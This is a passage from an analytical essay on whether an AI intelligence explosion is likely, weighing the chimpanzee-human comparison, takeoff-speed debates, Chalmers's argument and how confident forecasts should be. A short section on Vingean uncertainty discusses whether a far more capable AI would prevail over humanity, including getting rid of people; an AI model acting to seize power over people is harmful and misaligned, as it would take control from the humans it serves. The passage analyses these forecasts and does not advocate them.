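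The comparison still supports the possibility of superhuman AI. Evolution made a brain about three times as large, without radically changing its anatomy, and the eventual effect was enormous. In its reply to Chollet, MIRI proposes a useful test for arguments that superhuman AI is impossible, which is to ask why the same argument wouldn't also show that humans can't greatly outperform chimpanzees. Chollet had argued, for example, that a mind is limited by its environment, and that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. Both points also apply to chimpanzees, but neither kept humans from overtaking them.

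The test works only against general arguments of this kind. It gives no reason to doubt the claim that AI research will run short of compute for experiments, because that shortage would be a specific obstacle that human evolution never faced.

### Whether such a jump can happen only once

Vinding's main objection is that humans gained two abilities where there had been none, which can happen only once. They acquired a symbolic language that can express abstract ideas, and they began to improve on their ancestors' tools. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution, for example, but no refinement will match the step from having no theory to having one. An AI could know much more than we do without differing from us in the way we differ from chimpanzees, who have no theories at all.

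Vinding quotes a similar point from Robin Hanson, who rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they lack our ability to think abstractly.

The starting point was not quite zero, however. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that researchers now broadly accept that all the great apes have cultures of their own. Chimpanzee groups differ in ways that genes and surroundings can't fully explain. The remaining dispute is over whether apes learn from each other in the same way humans do. Humans seem to be set apart by how much their culture accumulates, which is a difference of degree.

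Small differences in how accurately a skill is copied can greatly change how long it survives. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how suddenly AI might improve, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the first error comes on the tenth attempt on average. At 95 per cent it comes on the twentieth, and at 99 per cent on the hundredth. Each further reduction in errors lengthens the chain more than the last, and a trained AI model can be copied without any error.

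Yudkowsky considers whether there is a one-time threshold that humans have only just crossed, since speech conveys knowledge slowly and inaccurately. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could share their thoughts directly might accomplish far more than we can. But the first bit of sharing may bring most of the benefit. A thousand minds that share 1 per cent of what they learn might outdo a hundred million that share nothing, while a thousand that share everything might still lose to a hundred million that share 1 per cent. He then asks why, in that case, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did.

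He is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but very sceptical that none remain. He is similarly sceptical that humans can already think any thinkable thought. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, which suggests that generality comes in degrees too.

Vinding also argues that there may be less room above human ability than people think. In chess, a beginner has a rating of around 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882, while estimates put the best possible machine at about 3,600. The human range is more than three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and the best possible machine. Computers took over four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human ability covers only a tiny part of the scale. But chess ability has a ceiling because every position has a best possible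 move, and no such ceiling is known for AI research. The gap above Carlsen is also large in practice, since a player rated 700 points below an opponent scores less than 2 per cent of the available points.

Vinding is right that AI will not repeat the sudden jump humans made when they acquired culture, because language models learn from human writing from the start. But AI may still cross other thresholds. For example, AI systems have always been easy to copy, but this matters much more once a single copy can do a researcher's whole job. We can't infer from the comparison with chimpanzees whether crossing that threshold would matter as much as language did.

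### What natural selection was selecting for

The AI safety researcher Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that AI will probably improve without a sudden jump. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his explanation of why human evolution seems to be an exception. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Chimpanzees don't survive by doing science or inventing technology, so natural selection hardly favoured those abilities in them.
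2. A simple change might therefore have made them much better at both.
3. As our ancestors' way of life changed, selection began to favour such abilities, which then improved quickly.
4. AI developers aim for useful systems all along, so they are unlikely to leave a simple and very useful change undiscovered for long.

As a loose analogy, suppose a car company spent thirty years tuning its engines for low fuel consumption. Its cars' top speed might hardly change. If the company then began tuning the engines for speed, the cars might get much faster within a few years because the aim had changed, even though the engineers were no better than before.

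Natural selection also couldn't favor traits for their future benefits. Knowledge passed down the generations greatly benefits a group, but the individual who passes it on gains very little, and natural selection acts mostly on individuals. Christiano concludes that evolution provides little evidence about AI, where "progress in usefulness is much more likely to be linear."

This is the best objection to using the chimpanzee comparison as a forecast. It explains the jump without assuming that intelligence has any special property, and it identifies a real difference between evolution and engineering. But the last step needs support, because researchers do overlook things. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which the field largely dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. The paper assigns only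 a 30 per cent credence to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

The essay also considers three reasons why other animals never developed much culture:

| Main reason | Credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Supports Christiano |
| Cultural skills are of little use without strong general and social skills | 40% | A jump is more plausible |
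| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | A jump is more plausible |

These are one person's very rough guesses, but they show that there are alternatives to Christiano's explanation. If culture became valuable only once other skills were good enough, AI might have similar thresholds, even if developers had aimed for useful systems from the beginning.

Developers also don't choose a system's abilities directly. They train it on something they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that other abilities will follow. Because those abilities are side effects of training, they could improve abruptly, for much the same reason that human technology did. The longer an important idea goes unnoticed, the more compute will be available when someone finds it, which could make the improvement larger.

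Experience with AI so far favours Christiano. A common rule for training language models is to increase the training data in proportion to the size of the model, so a model three times as large needs about nine times as much compute. If we compare a model's size to a brain's, which is a loose analogy at best, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute is equivalent to a step in size from chimpanzee to human about once a year. AI has improved very quickly over several such steps, but no single step has produced a difference like that between chimpanzees and humans. A new design could still matter more than a larger model, as Yudkowsky believes design mattered more than size for our ancestors.

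Even if Christiano is entirely right, an intelligence explosion isn't ruled out. He argues that before the most powerful AI arrives, slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast. So his disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about whether a sudden jump would come first.

Yudkowsky's claim that engineers work faster than natural selection is also easy to defend. By a standard formula, a mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000, which for humans is more than 20,000 years. An AI company can put a 3 per cent improvement into its next model. This supports the claim about speed, but it doesn't show that the improvements would come in one large jump.

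### One mind or a whole society

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry had. He expected many people to contribute inventions over decades, each making others possible.

Hanson argued that humans left chimpanzees so far behind because useful genes can't cross from one species to another. When our ancestors evolved a better brain, chimpanzees had no way to acquire it, so the improvement could spread only as humans multiplied. But people can copy each other's inventions or trade for them, which has limited how far any one inventor or nation can pull ahead. Hanson asked what would stop improvements in AI from spreading in the same way.

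Yudkowsky answered that improvements might spread among AI systems, but that people couldn't use them, because a person can't install a better algorithm in their own cortex the way they can buy a better tool. He also doubts that large groups of people think together very efficiently. MIRI's reply to Chollet describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who were led by four chess masters and discussed their moves in an online forum.

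Kasparov's chess game is weak evidence about an economy. His opponents all had to agree on one move at a time, so they couldn't specialise or trade, which is how large societies get most of their advantage. Hanson has the better case on leakage between AI companies. Dettmers observes that small companies such as Moonshot AI reached frontier performance without many resources, as Hanson would have expected. Yudkowsky has the better case on leakage from machines to people.

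Hanson's argument mainly concerns who would benefit. If ideas spread easily, one AI project is less likely to pull far ahead of the rest, but AI as a whole could still improve explosively. Easy copying might even speed up progress, because companies could build on each other's discoveries.

### Whether human level is a tipping point

Walsh's example of a fast-thinking dog, which has speed without intelligence, doesn't count against the comparison with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point: the dominant species isn't the one with the fastest neurons. Both believe that the design of a mind matters more than its speed. Walsh adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which faster processing may not shorten.

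Walsh's objection to treating human intelligence as a tipping point is more relevant. Human ability lies on a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people, and people vary widely. Walsh therefore asks whether runaway growth would begin when a machine passes the average person or only when it passes the cleverest person who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin showed that humans are less special than they had believed, and Walsh expects AI to show the same.

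One possible answer is that humans are the only animals able to design new intelligence. Walsh replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. We may not be clever enough to build an AI that can start an explosion, and even an AI cleverer than us may not be able to start one.

He is right that nothing special has to happen at the human level. But he allows that some level could be a tipping point, and an explosion requires only one such level. The relevant threshold is the ability to do AI research without people, which AI may reach earlier or later than human-level performance in other fields.

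Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's own intelligence, and he considers this argument among the strongest. People improve at a particular skill much more easily than at learning in general, and scores on intelligence tests have risen only slowly over the past century. When he wrote in 2016, systems for recognising speech and images had improved enormously, but people had made all the improvements to the underlying learning algorithms.

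His evidence about machines is now out of date, since AI already does a growing share of AI research. His evidence about people still stands, but the obvious explanation is that people can't edit their own brains or run a thousand altered copies of themselves to see which learns best. AI systems can do the equivalent, but this doesn't guarantee they will find improvements.

### Whether the gains would feed on themselves

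Natural selection, not human design, improved the human brain. Yudkowsky stresses that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to make their neurons faster, and he treats this as a reason to expect AI to grow much faster than human civilisation did. It also means that human evolution contains no example of the loop that an intelligence explosion requires, in which better minds design still better minds.

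Yudkowsky thinks a weaker kind of feedback could have helped drive human evolution. A better algorithm makes a larger brain more useful, and a larger brain makes further improvements to its algorithms more useful. But this process took millions of years, and natural selection still produced all the improvements.

Yudkowsky's argument for a faster loop is therefore indirect. He asks how much ability natural selection produced for a given amount of effort, then imagines the improved minds supplying the effort themselves. If their effort is proportional to their ability, the loop speeds up when doubling the total effort more than doubles ability. The same threshold applies to the returns to research, which Yudkowsky is in effect trying to estimate from fossils instead of company data.

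He offers several reasons to think they were not falling sharply. Human ancestors took about 1.8 million years to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, and longer to reach *Homo erectus* from earlier apes that walked upright. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the later stage should have taken far longer than the earlier one. Other species should also have had time to catch up, yet no other animal comes close.

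The growth of the human brain also suggests that extra thinking was useful, because the brain consumes about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, evolution would have used better algorithms to shrink the brain and save energy. Similarly, when lamps become more efficient, people may use so much more light that they spend more on it.

These are reasonable arguments against the view that each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since a brain three or four times as large was enough. But they don't establish how much improvement a given amount of selection produces. Once hominids began to compete mainly through their wits, selection for intelligence may have become much stronger. The later stage could then have been short because of this stronger selection, not because improvement stayed easy. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably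 intensified, but replies that mutations with very small benefits rarely spread, so the benefit of each successful mutation can't have fallen too far. However, that benefit is measured in surviving offspring, and a slightly cleverer animal may leave many more offspring without being much better at solving problems, for instance if potential mates prefer it.

There are also signs that the benefits eventually levelled off. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky concludes that selection for brain size itself has not been strong in very recent evolutionary history. Part of the reason may be that larger heads make birth more difficult, a constraint that doesn't apply to data centres.

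Fossil skulls can't show whether doubling the effort yielded slightly more or slightly less than a doubling of ability, because nobody knows how strong the selection was or how to convert brain volume into skill at designing minds.

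## Arguments that predict an outcome without showing the path

Neither fossils nor company data can show what happens once AI does all the research on AI, so people on both sides rely on general arguments. Believers argue that minds much better than ours would find some way to keep improving, and sceptics argue that something would stop them, but neither side names the way or the obstacle. Both are arguing non-constructively, which means they conclude that something exists or will happen without showing the steps that lead to it. Leaving out the steps is a weakness, but it doesn't always make an argument invalid. Mathematicians accept some non-constructive proofs, including one about the board game Hex.

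### A game the first player can always win

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain of stones. Around 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can always win. Hamkins and Leonessi (2022), in *Infinite Hex is a draw*, give the proof in roughly these steps:

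1. Hex is finite and involves no luck or hidden information. In any such game, either the first player can force a win, or the second player can, or both can force a draw.
2. A full Hex board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so there are no draws.
3. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, as if the stone weren't there. An extra stone never harms its owner, so the first player would win too.
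4. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy.
5. The first player must therefore have one.

The proof, as set out in *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016), works by eliminating two of the three possible outcomes. It doesn't show where to put the first stone. Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026) note in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* that people know explicit winning strategies only for fairly small boards. Even for the 5 × 5 board, a conjecture from 2004 remained open until they proved that the first player can't guarantee a winning chain of fewer than seven stones.

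Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* that, for a broad class of games, finding a winning move can be extremely hard for a computer even when an argument like Nash's guarantees that there is one. Their simple illustration adds an opening move to any game that can't end in a draw, letting the first player choose which side to play. The first player can now always win, because one of the two sides must have a winning strategy. But the first player has to solve the original game to know which side to choose.

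Nash's proof is reliable because the rules are fixed and the list of outcomes is complete. It covers every strategy, including those nobody has thought of. If one condition changes, the conclusion can fail. Hamkins and Leonessi show that either player can force a draw on an infinite Hex board. In a variant called Rex, the player who completes a chain loses, so an extra stone can be a disadvantage. The first player can win Rex if the board has an even number of cells per side; otherwise the second player can.

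Proving that somebody *can* win is also different from predicting that they will. Hamkins and Leonessi illustrate their paper with a game they played against each other, in which the player who moved first lost.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves. So a weaker player can't predict every move of a much stronger program, but can still predict that it will win. This is called Vingean uncertainty, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, limits the idea to games too complicated for perfect play, which excludes noughts and crosses because a person can learn to play it perfectly.

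A reader objects on the same page that a person could predict the program's moves by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, but it would take far too long, so the principle is about what people can foresee in time.

The forecast of the result doesn't come from forecasts of the moves. Suppose the program has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 per cent chance. You would give the same odds for a player who picks moves at random, but you would expect the program to win and the random player to lose.

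Your confidence in the program comes from its record. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points, and people can check that figure against enormous numbers of games. The games all have the same rules, the same starting position and three possible results.

Even in chess, ratings become a poor guide when conditions change. One rule of thumb values a pawn at about 200 rating points, so a program rated 3,500 that started without its queen would play like someone rated about 1,500 and lose to any grandmaster. That estimate stretches the rule a long way and may be wrong, but in chess people can test it by playing a few hundred games without the queen.

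Nobody has a record like this for power over the world. History has happened only once, without agreed rules or a complete list of results. People and AI systems may not form two opposing sides, one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and an AI system may not be trying to win anything. It is also unclear whether winning would mean owning more than people do or getting rid of them. The forecast that a far more capable AI would prevail over humanity therefore depends on loose analogies, such as the one with humans and chimpanzees, rather than on a measured frequency.

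An intelligence explosion depends more on overcoming obstacles than on beating an opponent. Someone might accept that compute for experiments is scarce and still argue that millions of AI researchers would overcome the shortage in some way we can't foresee. Vingean uncertainty supports part of this argument. If there is a way, better researchers are more likely to find it, and our failure to think of one is only weak evidence that none exists. But even the strongest chess program can't win with a lone king, because no sequence of moves from that position leads to a win. The comparison with chess assumes a winnable position, and sceptics dispute that AI research is in one.

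### From brains to machines

Brains are physical objects that think, so physics allows physical objects to think. Many people conclude that machines could have the same abilities. Chalmers gives a version of this argument with three premises:

1. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
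3. An emulation like this would be a human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. One of the main objections he considers comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human thought goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a machine that uses whatever physical process the brain uses. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a person's behaviour might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system that behaved like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. Both answers seem right when the question is what AI can do. Chalmers concedes that the argument could fail if something non-physical controls the brain, but he sees little evidence for that.

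Another objection is that something's existence doesn't prove that people can make it in a different way. Computers can't even track a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) for long, because tiny errors grow until the simulation and the real pendulum diverge. But the simulated pendulum still swings like a double pendulum. Similarly, an emulated mathematician could have different thoughts from the original's, as long as they were equally good.

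The objection is stronger when it concerns time and cost. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines around 1500. He was right that people could fly, but the Wright brothers didn't make their first powered flight until 1903, and their aeroplane had fixed wings instead of flapping ones like a bird's.

Chalmers also argues that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too, and much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom reply that evolution may almost never produce intelligence. We would see a success on our own planet however rare successes are, because otherwise we wouldn't exist to see it. Partly for this reason, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument only a secondary role in his later reply to critics. But he agrees with Shulman and Bostrom that the separate evolution of intelligence in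 animals such as octopuses is some evidence that it isn't so rare.

The argument from brains matters less than it did in 2010, because AI has since done work that only brains could do then, such as finding the core of the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The remaining dispute is over how far and how fast AI can improve itself, and brains provide no evidence about that because no brain has ever redesigned itself.

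### Chalmers's argument for superintelligence

Chalmers's main argument uses three levels of ability. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs roughly as follows, and Chalmers adds to every line the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing of a certain kind intervenes:

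1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once they have built it, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will lead to AI++ within decades.
4. So AI++ will also arrive within centuries, loosely speaking.

The arguments from brains and evolution support the first premise. For the second, Chalmers argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Ordinary reproduction is a method that can't be extended, since it creates human-level intelligence but getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. He thinks programs and learning algorithms are different because people can nearly always improve them.

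The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 such steps are enough, so the thesis doesn't have to hold for ever or for every kind of machine.

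Even if all the premises are true, they don't establish an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress within months. The third premise allows decades. If the 49 steps were spread evenly over thirty years, intelligence would grow at a steady rate of about 17 per cent a year. Chalmers thinks years would also be a reasonable estimate, because AI runs on fast hardware, but that is an extra claim about speed.

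Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that the phrase "absent defeaters" excludes anything that might get in the way. That would make Chalmers's conclusion trivial, but his definition is narrower. If the ability itself runs out, because each gain is smaller than the last, his argument fails.

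But Chalmers also counts shortages of resources as defeaters, while admitting that the line is blurry. This weakens the argument. If AI researchers can't make progress because they lack the compute for experiments, he could say that they had the ability but not the means, and his conclusion would survive even though there was no superintelligence. The best current objection to an intelligence explosion, that compute will limit research, may therefore fall under his exception.

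Thorstad attacks the proportionality thesis instead. Chalmers supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differed relatively little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. A sceptic can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as if they were the same. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him, but they couldn't design computers.

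Both criticisms are right about the example. Chalmers can avoid the second, because he also states his argument without mentioning intelligence. That version needs only some ability, such as programming skill, that makes a system better at building its successors. But someone still has to show that a real ability works like this over enough steps. The Turing example can't show this, and neither can Thorstad's examples of drugs and crops, which come from other fields.

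Even the people who replied to Chalmers paid little attention to the proportionality thesis. A journal published 26 commentaries on his paper, and he counted seven of the writers as wholehearted sceptics. Only three of those seven addressed his arguments in detail, and Chalmers was disappointed that nobody concentrated on the thesis. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came closest when he objected that a series of shrinking gains can level off. Chalmers answered that his argument requires gains of at least a fixed size. That resolves the logical objection, but McDermott could still ask why the gains should stay that large in practice.

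Chalmers also argued that even if AI could never think much better than people, speed and numbers might be enough. He imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. This is a better argument for an explosion than the original because it doesn't assume a new kind of mind, though it does assume that experiments can keep up with the faster thinking.

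A teacher in one of his audiences suggested a parody. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, including training teachers. The superteacher could then train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and human brains limit what anyone can learn. AI may well be different in both respects. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't support the conclusion.

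### From possible to inevitable

Each of these arguments supports a modest claim, but people often use it to argue for a bolder one. The table lists what they would have to add to justify the bolder claim.

| Argument | What it supports | To reach "probable" | To reach "inevitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger chess program wins | It will probably win under the conditions in which people measured it | For other contests: they resemble chess closely enough, and a way to win exists | No accident or change of rules can alter the result |
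| Brains exist | Human-level machines are physically possible | People can find and afford a design in the time available | Somebody will keep trying, and nobody can stop them |
| Chalmers's argument | Superintelligence follows if the premises hold and no defeater occurs | The gains stay large for enough steps, and defeaters are unlikely | The gains can't shrink too soon, and no defeater can occur |

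Some writers have claimed that an AI-driven transformation is inevitable. In 1983 Vinge argued that people could be more certain of the coming singularity than of the technical process behind it, which he thought nobody could yet predict. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call this position strong transformationalism. A weaker position holds that a transformation is likely. Bostrom, for example, thought it depended on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold but that nobody could guarantee either.

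By 1993 Vinge had added the claim that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. When Chalmers spoke at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff similarly agreed that the US government wouldn't prevent the development of such machines, because a foreign power might then get them first. The argument therefore also depends on whether governments can cooperate.

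Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, argues that superintelligence is not inevitable within any period that matters now. He objects that the word "inevitable" sets no time limit. Human extinction is also inevitable in the long run, but it doesn't follow that we should bring it about today. He proposes saying "5-inevitable" or "10-inevitable" instead, where the number is a count of years. He argues that only a few companies can push AI forward, that they spend hundreds of billions of dollars to do it, and that they have little political power to resist regulation. He also argues that societies have given up valuable technologies before, such as nuclear power, and that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be a disaster, so can people in China.

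Borretti is right about the word, and his point about concentration is a good reason to think governments could stop the leading companies in the next few years. The point is weaker over longer periods. If the compute needed for a fixed task keeps falling about fourfold a year, many more organisations could afford today's largest projects within five years. A ban might therefore have to become much stricter over time.

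Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that expects its rivals to succeed has a reason to hurry, which gives its rivals the same reason. But this works only if the technology is feasible, and belief would not keep the returns to research above one.

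Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute is mainly philosophical and depends on people's assumptions about history. That fairly described much of the debate when they wrote in January 2025. It's less true now that METR and others measure the speed of AI research, although the most useful figures are still secret.

### Predicting the end but not the middle

Critics of confident forecasts about AI often argue, reasonably, that anyone who knows where AI is heading should be able to predict some of what happens on the way, so that other people can check the theory before it's too late. The usual reply is that some outcomes are easier to predict than the steps that lead to them.

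We can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the path to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can tell in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about one in a quintillion. Chemists can often predict a reaction's products without knowing which short-lived substances form along the way.

But these forecasts come from theories that do predict intermediate events. The theory of decay predicts that half of a large sample will remain after one minute, and a quarter after two. A model that forecasts the climate of 2100 also forecasts temperatures for 2040 and 2070, though it can't predict the weather on a particular day. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can calculate where it will be next month. So it's fair to demand predictions about the quantities a theory describes, though not about every detail.

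The theory that returns to research are above one passes this test. If AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software efficiency should take less time than the last. If doublings took longer and longer under those conditions, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

A different version holds that the feedback loop will look weak until AI takes over the last of the human work, and will then suddenly become strong. This may be true, but until then it predicts much the same data as the sceptics do, so a year with little sign of acceleration is not evidence for or against it. Its supporters need other evidence, such as measurements of how much the remaining human work slows progress.

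Several earlier predictions have failed. Chalmers lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky's 1996 forecast, later abandoned, of a singularity by 2021. Borretti observes that some people imagined a lone genius finding the right algorithm and running a superintelligence on a laptop, and that we don't live in that world. A wrong date or route doesn't refute the predicted outcome, but it reduces confidence in that outcome when the same picture of AI produced both. In the other direction, Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, which looks too conservative sixteen years later.

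### Impossibility claims that name no barrier

"Nothing grows for ever" is also a non-constructive argument. It predicts that something will stop AI from improving without identifying what.

Such a claim can be sound. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without finding the part that fails, because the conservation of energy applies to every possible machine, just as the list of outcomes in Hex covers every possible game. But nobody knows of a comparable law for AI research, so a sceptic who names no barrier has shown only that growth must stop somewhere.

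The forecaster Theodore Modis holds that everything subject to competition eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at around 72 per cent, though he offered the figure only as a rough idea. According to Fisher and Severini, the share in the United States is now about 92 per cent. A ceiling certainly existed, since no more than 100 per cent of people can use the internet, but knowing this did not keep Modis from misjudging where growth would slow down.

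Sceptics can also cite a real but irrelevant barrier. Selmer Bringsjord, one of Chalmers's critics, argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class, and therefore can never create superintelligence. Chalmers replies that the range from mice to Einstein fits within the class of ordinary computers, and that nothing suggests people are near the top of it. Other critics argued that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. They may have been right about the AI of their day, but they gave no reason why engineers couldn't supply what was missing.

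A sceptic who argues that an explosion is unlikely because there is a limit needs evidence that the limit is close to the present level. The sceptic can call an explosion impossible only after showing that every route runs into the limit. The shortage of compute for experiments is a much better objection than a general appeal to limits, because it concerns a particular input and a quantity that people can measure.

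### How to weigh an argument of this kind

These questions apply both to forecasts of an explosion and to claims that one can't happen:

1. What exactly would happen, how large would it be, and by when?
2. Does the argument cover every possible outcome and every route, or only those that somebody has thought of?
3. Has anyone tested the same kind of inference on many similar cases, and how often was it right?
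4. Where does "can" turn into "will" or "must", and what supports the change?
5. Would the same reasoning also prove something false, such as a teaching explosion?
6. What should we see in the next year or two if the argument is wrong?

The claim that AI researchers will find a way round the shortage of compute doesn't specify when, or how much faster research would go. A more specific version would be that research will go ten times as fast within two years of full automation, on the same chips. No law guarantees that this is possible. Human researchers have often learned to get more from small experiments, which is some support, but nobody has a record of how far better researchers can take this. The prediction therefore rests mostly on a guess. A company could replace part of the guess with data by giving weaker and stronger AI systems the same research problem and measuring how much compute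 each needs to solve it. If the stronger systems needed almost as much as the weaker ones, that would be evidence against the claim.

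## How confident to be that it will or will not happen

An argument can pass all of these checks and still contain an unnoticed mistake, which matters most for people who are nearly certain. In the related debate over whether AI will cause a catastrophe, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at effectively zero. Some people are just as sure about an intelligence explosion, but it's hard to find an argument on either side reliable enough to justify that certainty.

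### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to believe after reading a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's reasoning is sound. A reader also has to allow for the case in which it isn't:

P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

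Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds about one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

It is optimistic to assume that only one argument in a thousand is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Researchers who checked a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results. Arguments about an intelligence explosion are presumably wrong more often than that, since nobody can yet test them directly.

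The table applies the rule to one argument on each side. The inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Argument that an explosion is very unlikely | Argument that it is nearly certain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an explosion if the argument is sound | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| Chance that the argument is sound | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of an explosion if it is unsound | 20% | 10% |
| Calculation | 0.09% + 2% | 49.5% + 5% |
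| Result | about 2% | about 55% |

In the first column, nearly all of the 2 per cent comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A sceptic who improved the argument until it implied odds of one in a million would still end up at 2 per cent. Checking the argument would lower the result much more, to 0.3 per cent if the sceptic could be 99 per cent sure that it was sound.

The rule applies equally to people who are confident that an intelligence explosion will happen. Suppose someone has an argument that it is certain to happen, and would put the probability at 50 per cent without that argument. To reach 99 per cent, they must be 98 per cent sure that the argument is sound.

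The third row, which is the easiest to get wrong, should reflect all of a person's other evidence, including the historical record. Refuting an argument against an explosion doesn't supply an argument for one, so the figure need not be close to 50 per cent. If it were 1 per cent instead of 20, the first result would be about 0.2 per cent.

A claim of impossibility needs the same correction. Even a premise with decades of expert support can fail, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026.

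To judge how reliable an argument is, Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately at its theory, its model and its calculations. Take Whitfill and Wu's finding that extra researchers can hardly replace experiments. The theory is that labour and compute combine with a fixed elasticity. The model counts experiments near the scale of the largest systems, and assumes that companies always split their compute in the same ratio. The calculations could contain an ordinary slip. If these three parts had chances of 90, 60 and 95 per cent of being good enough, the whole argument would have a chance of only about 51 per cent. (These numbers are invented too, but the model does look like the weakest part.)

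Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong changes forecasts in the middle of the scale much less than extreme ones. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of progress in one year at about 60 per cent, once AI has taken over all the research. If their model has a 70 per cent chance of being sound, and the figure would otherwise be 30 per cent, the result is 51 per cent. We must still multiply this by the chance that full automation arrives by the date in question.

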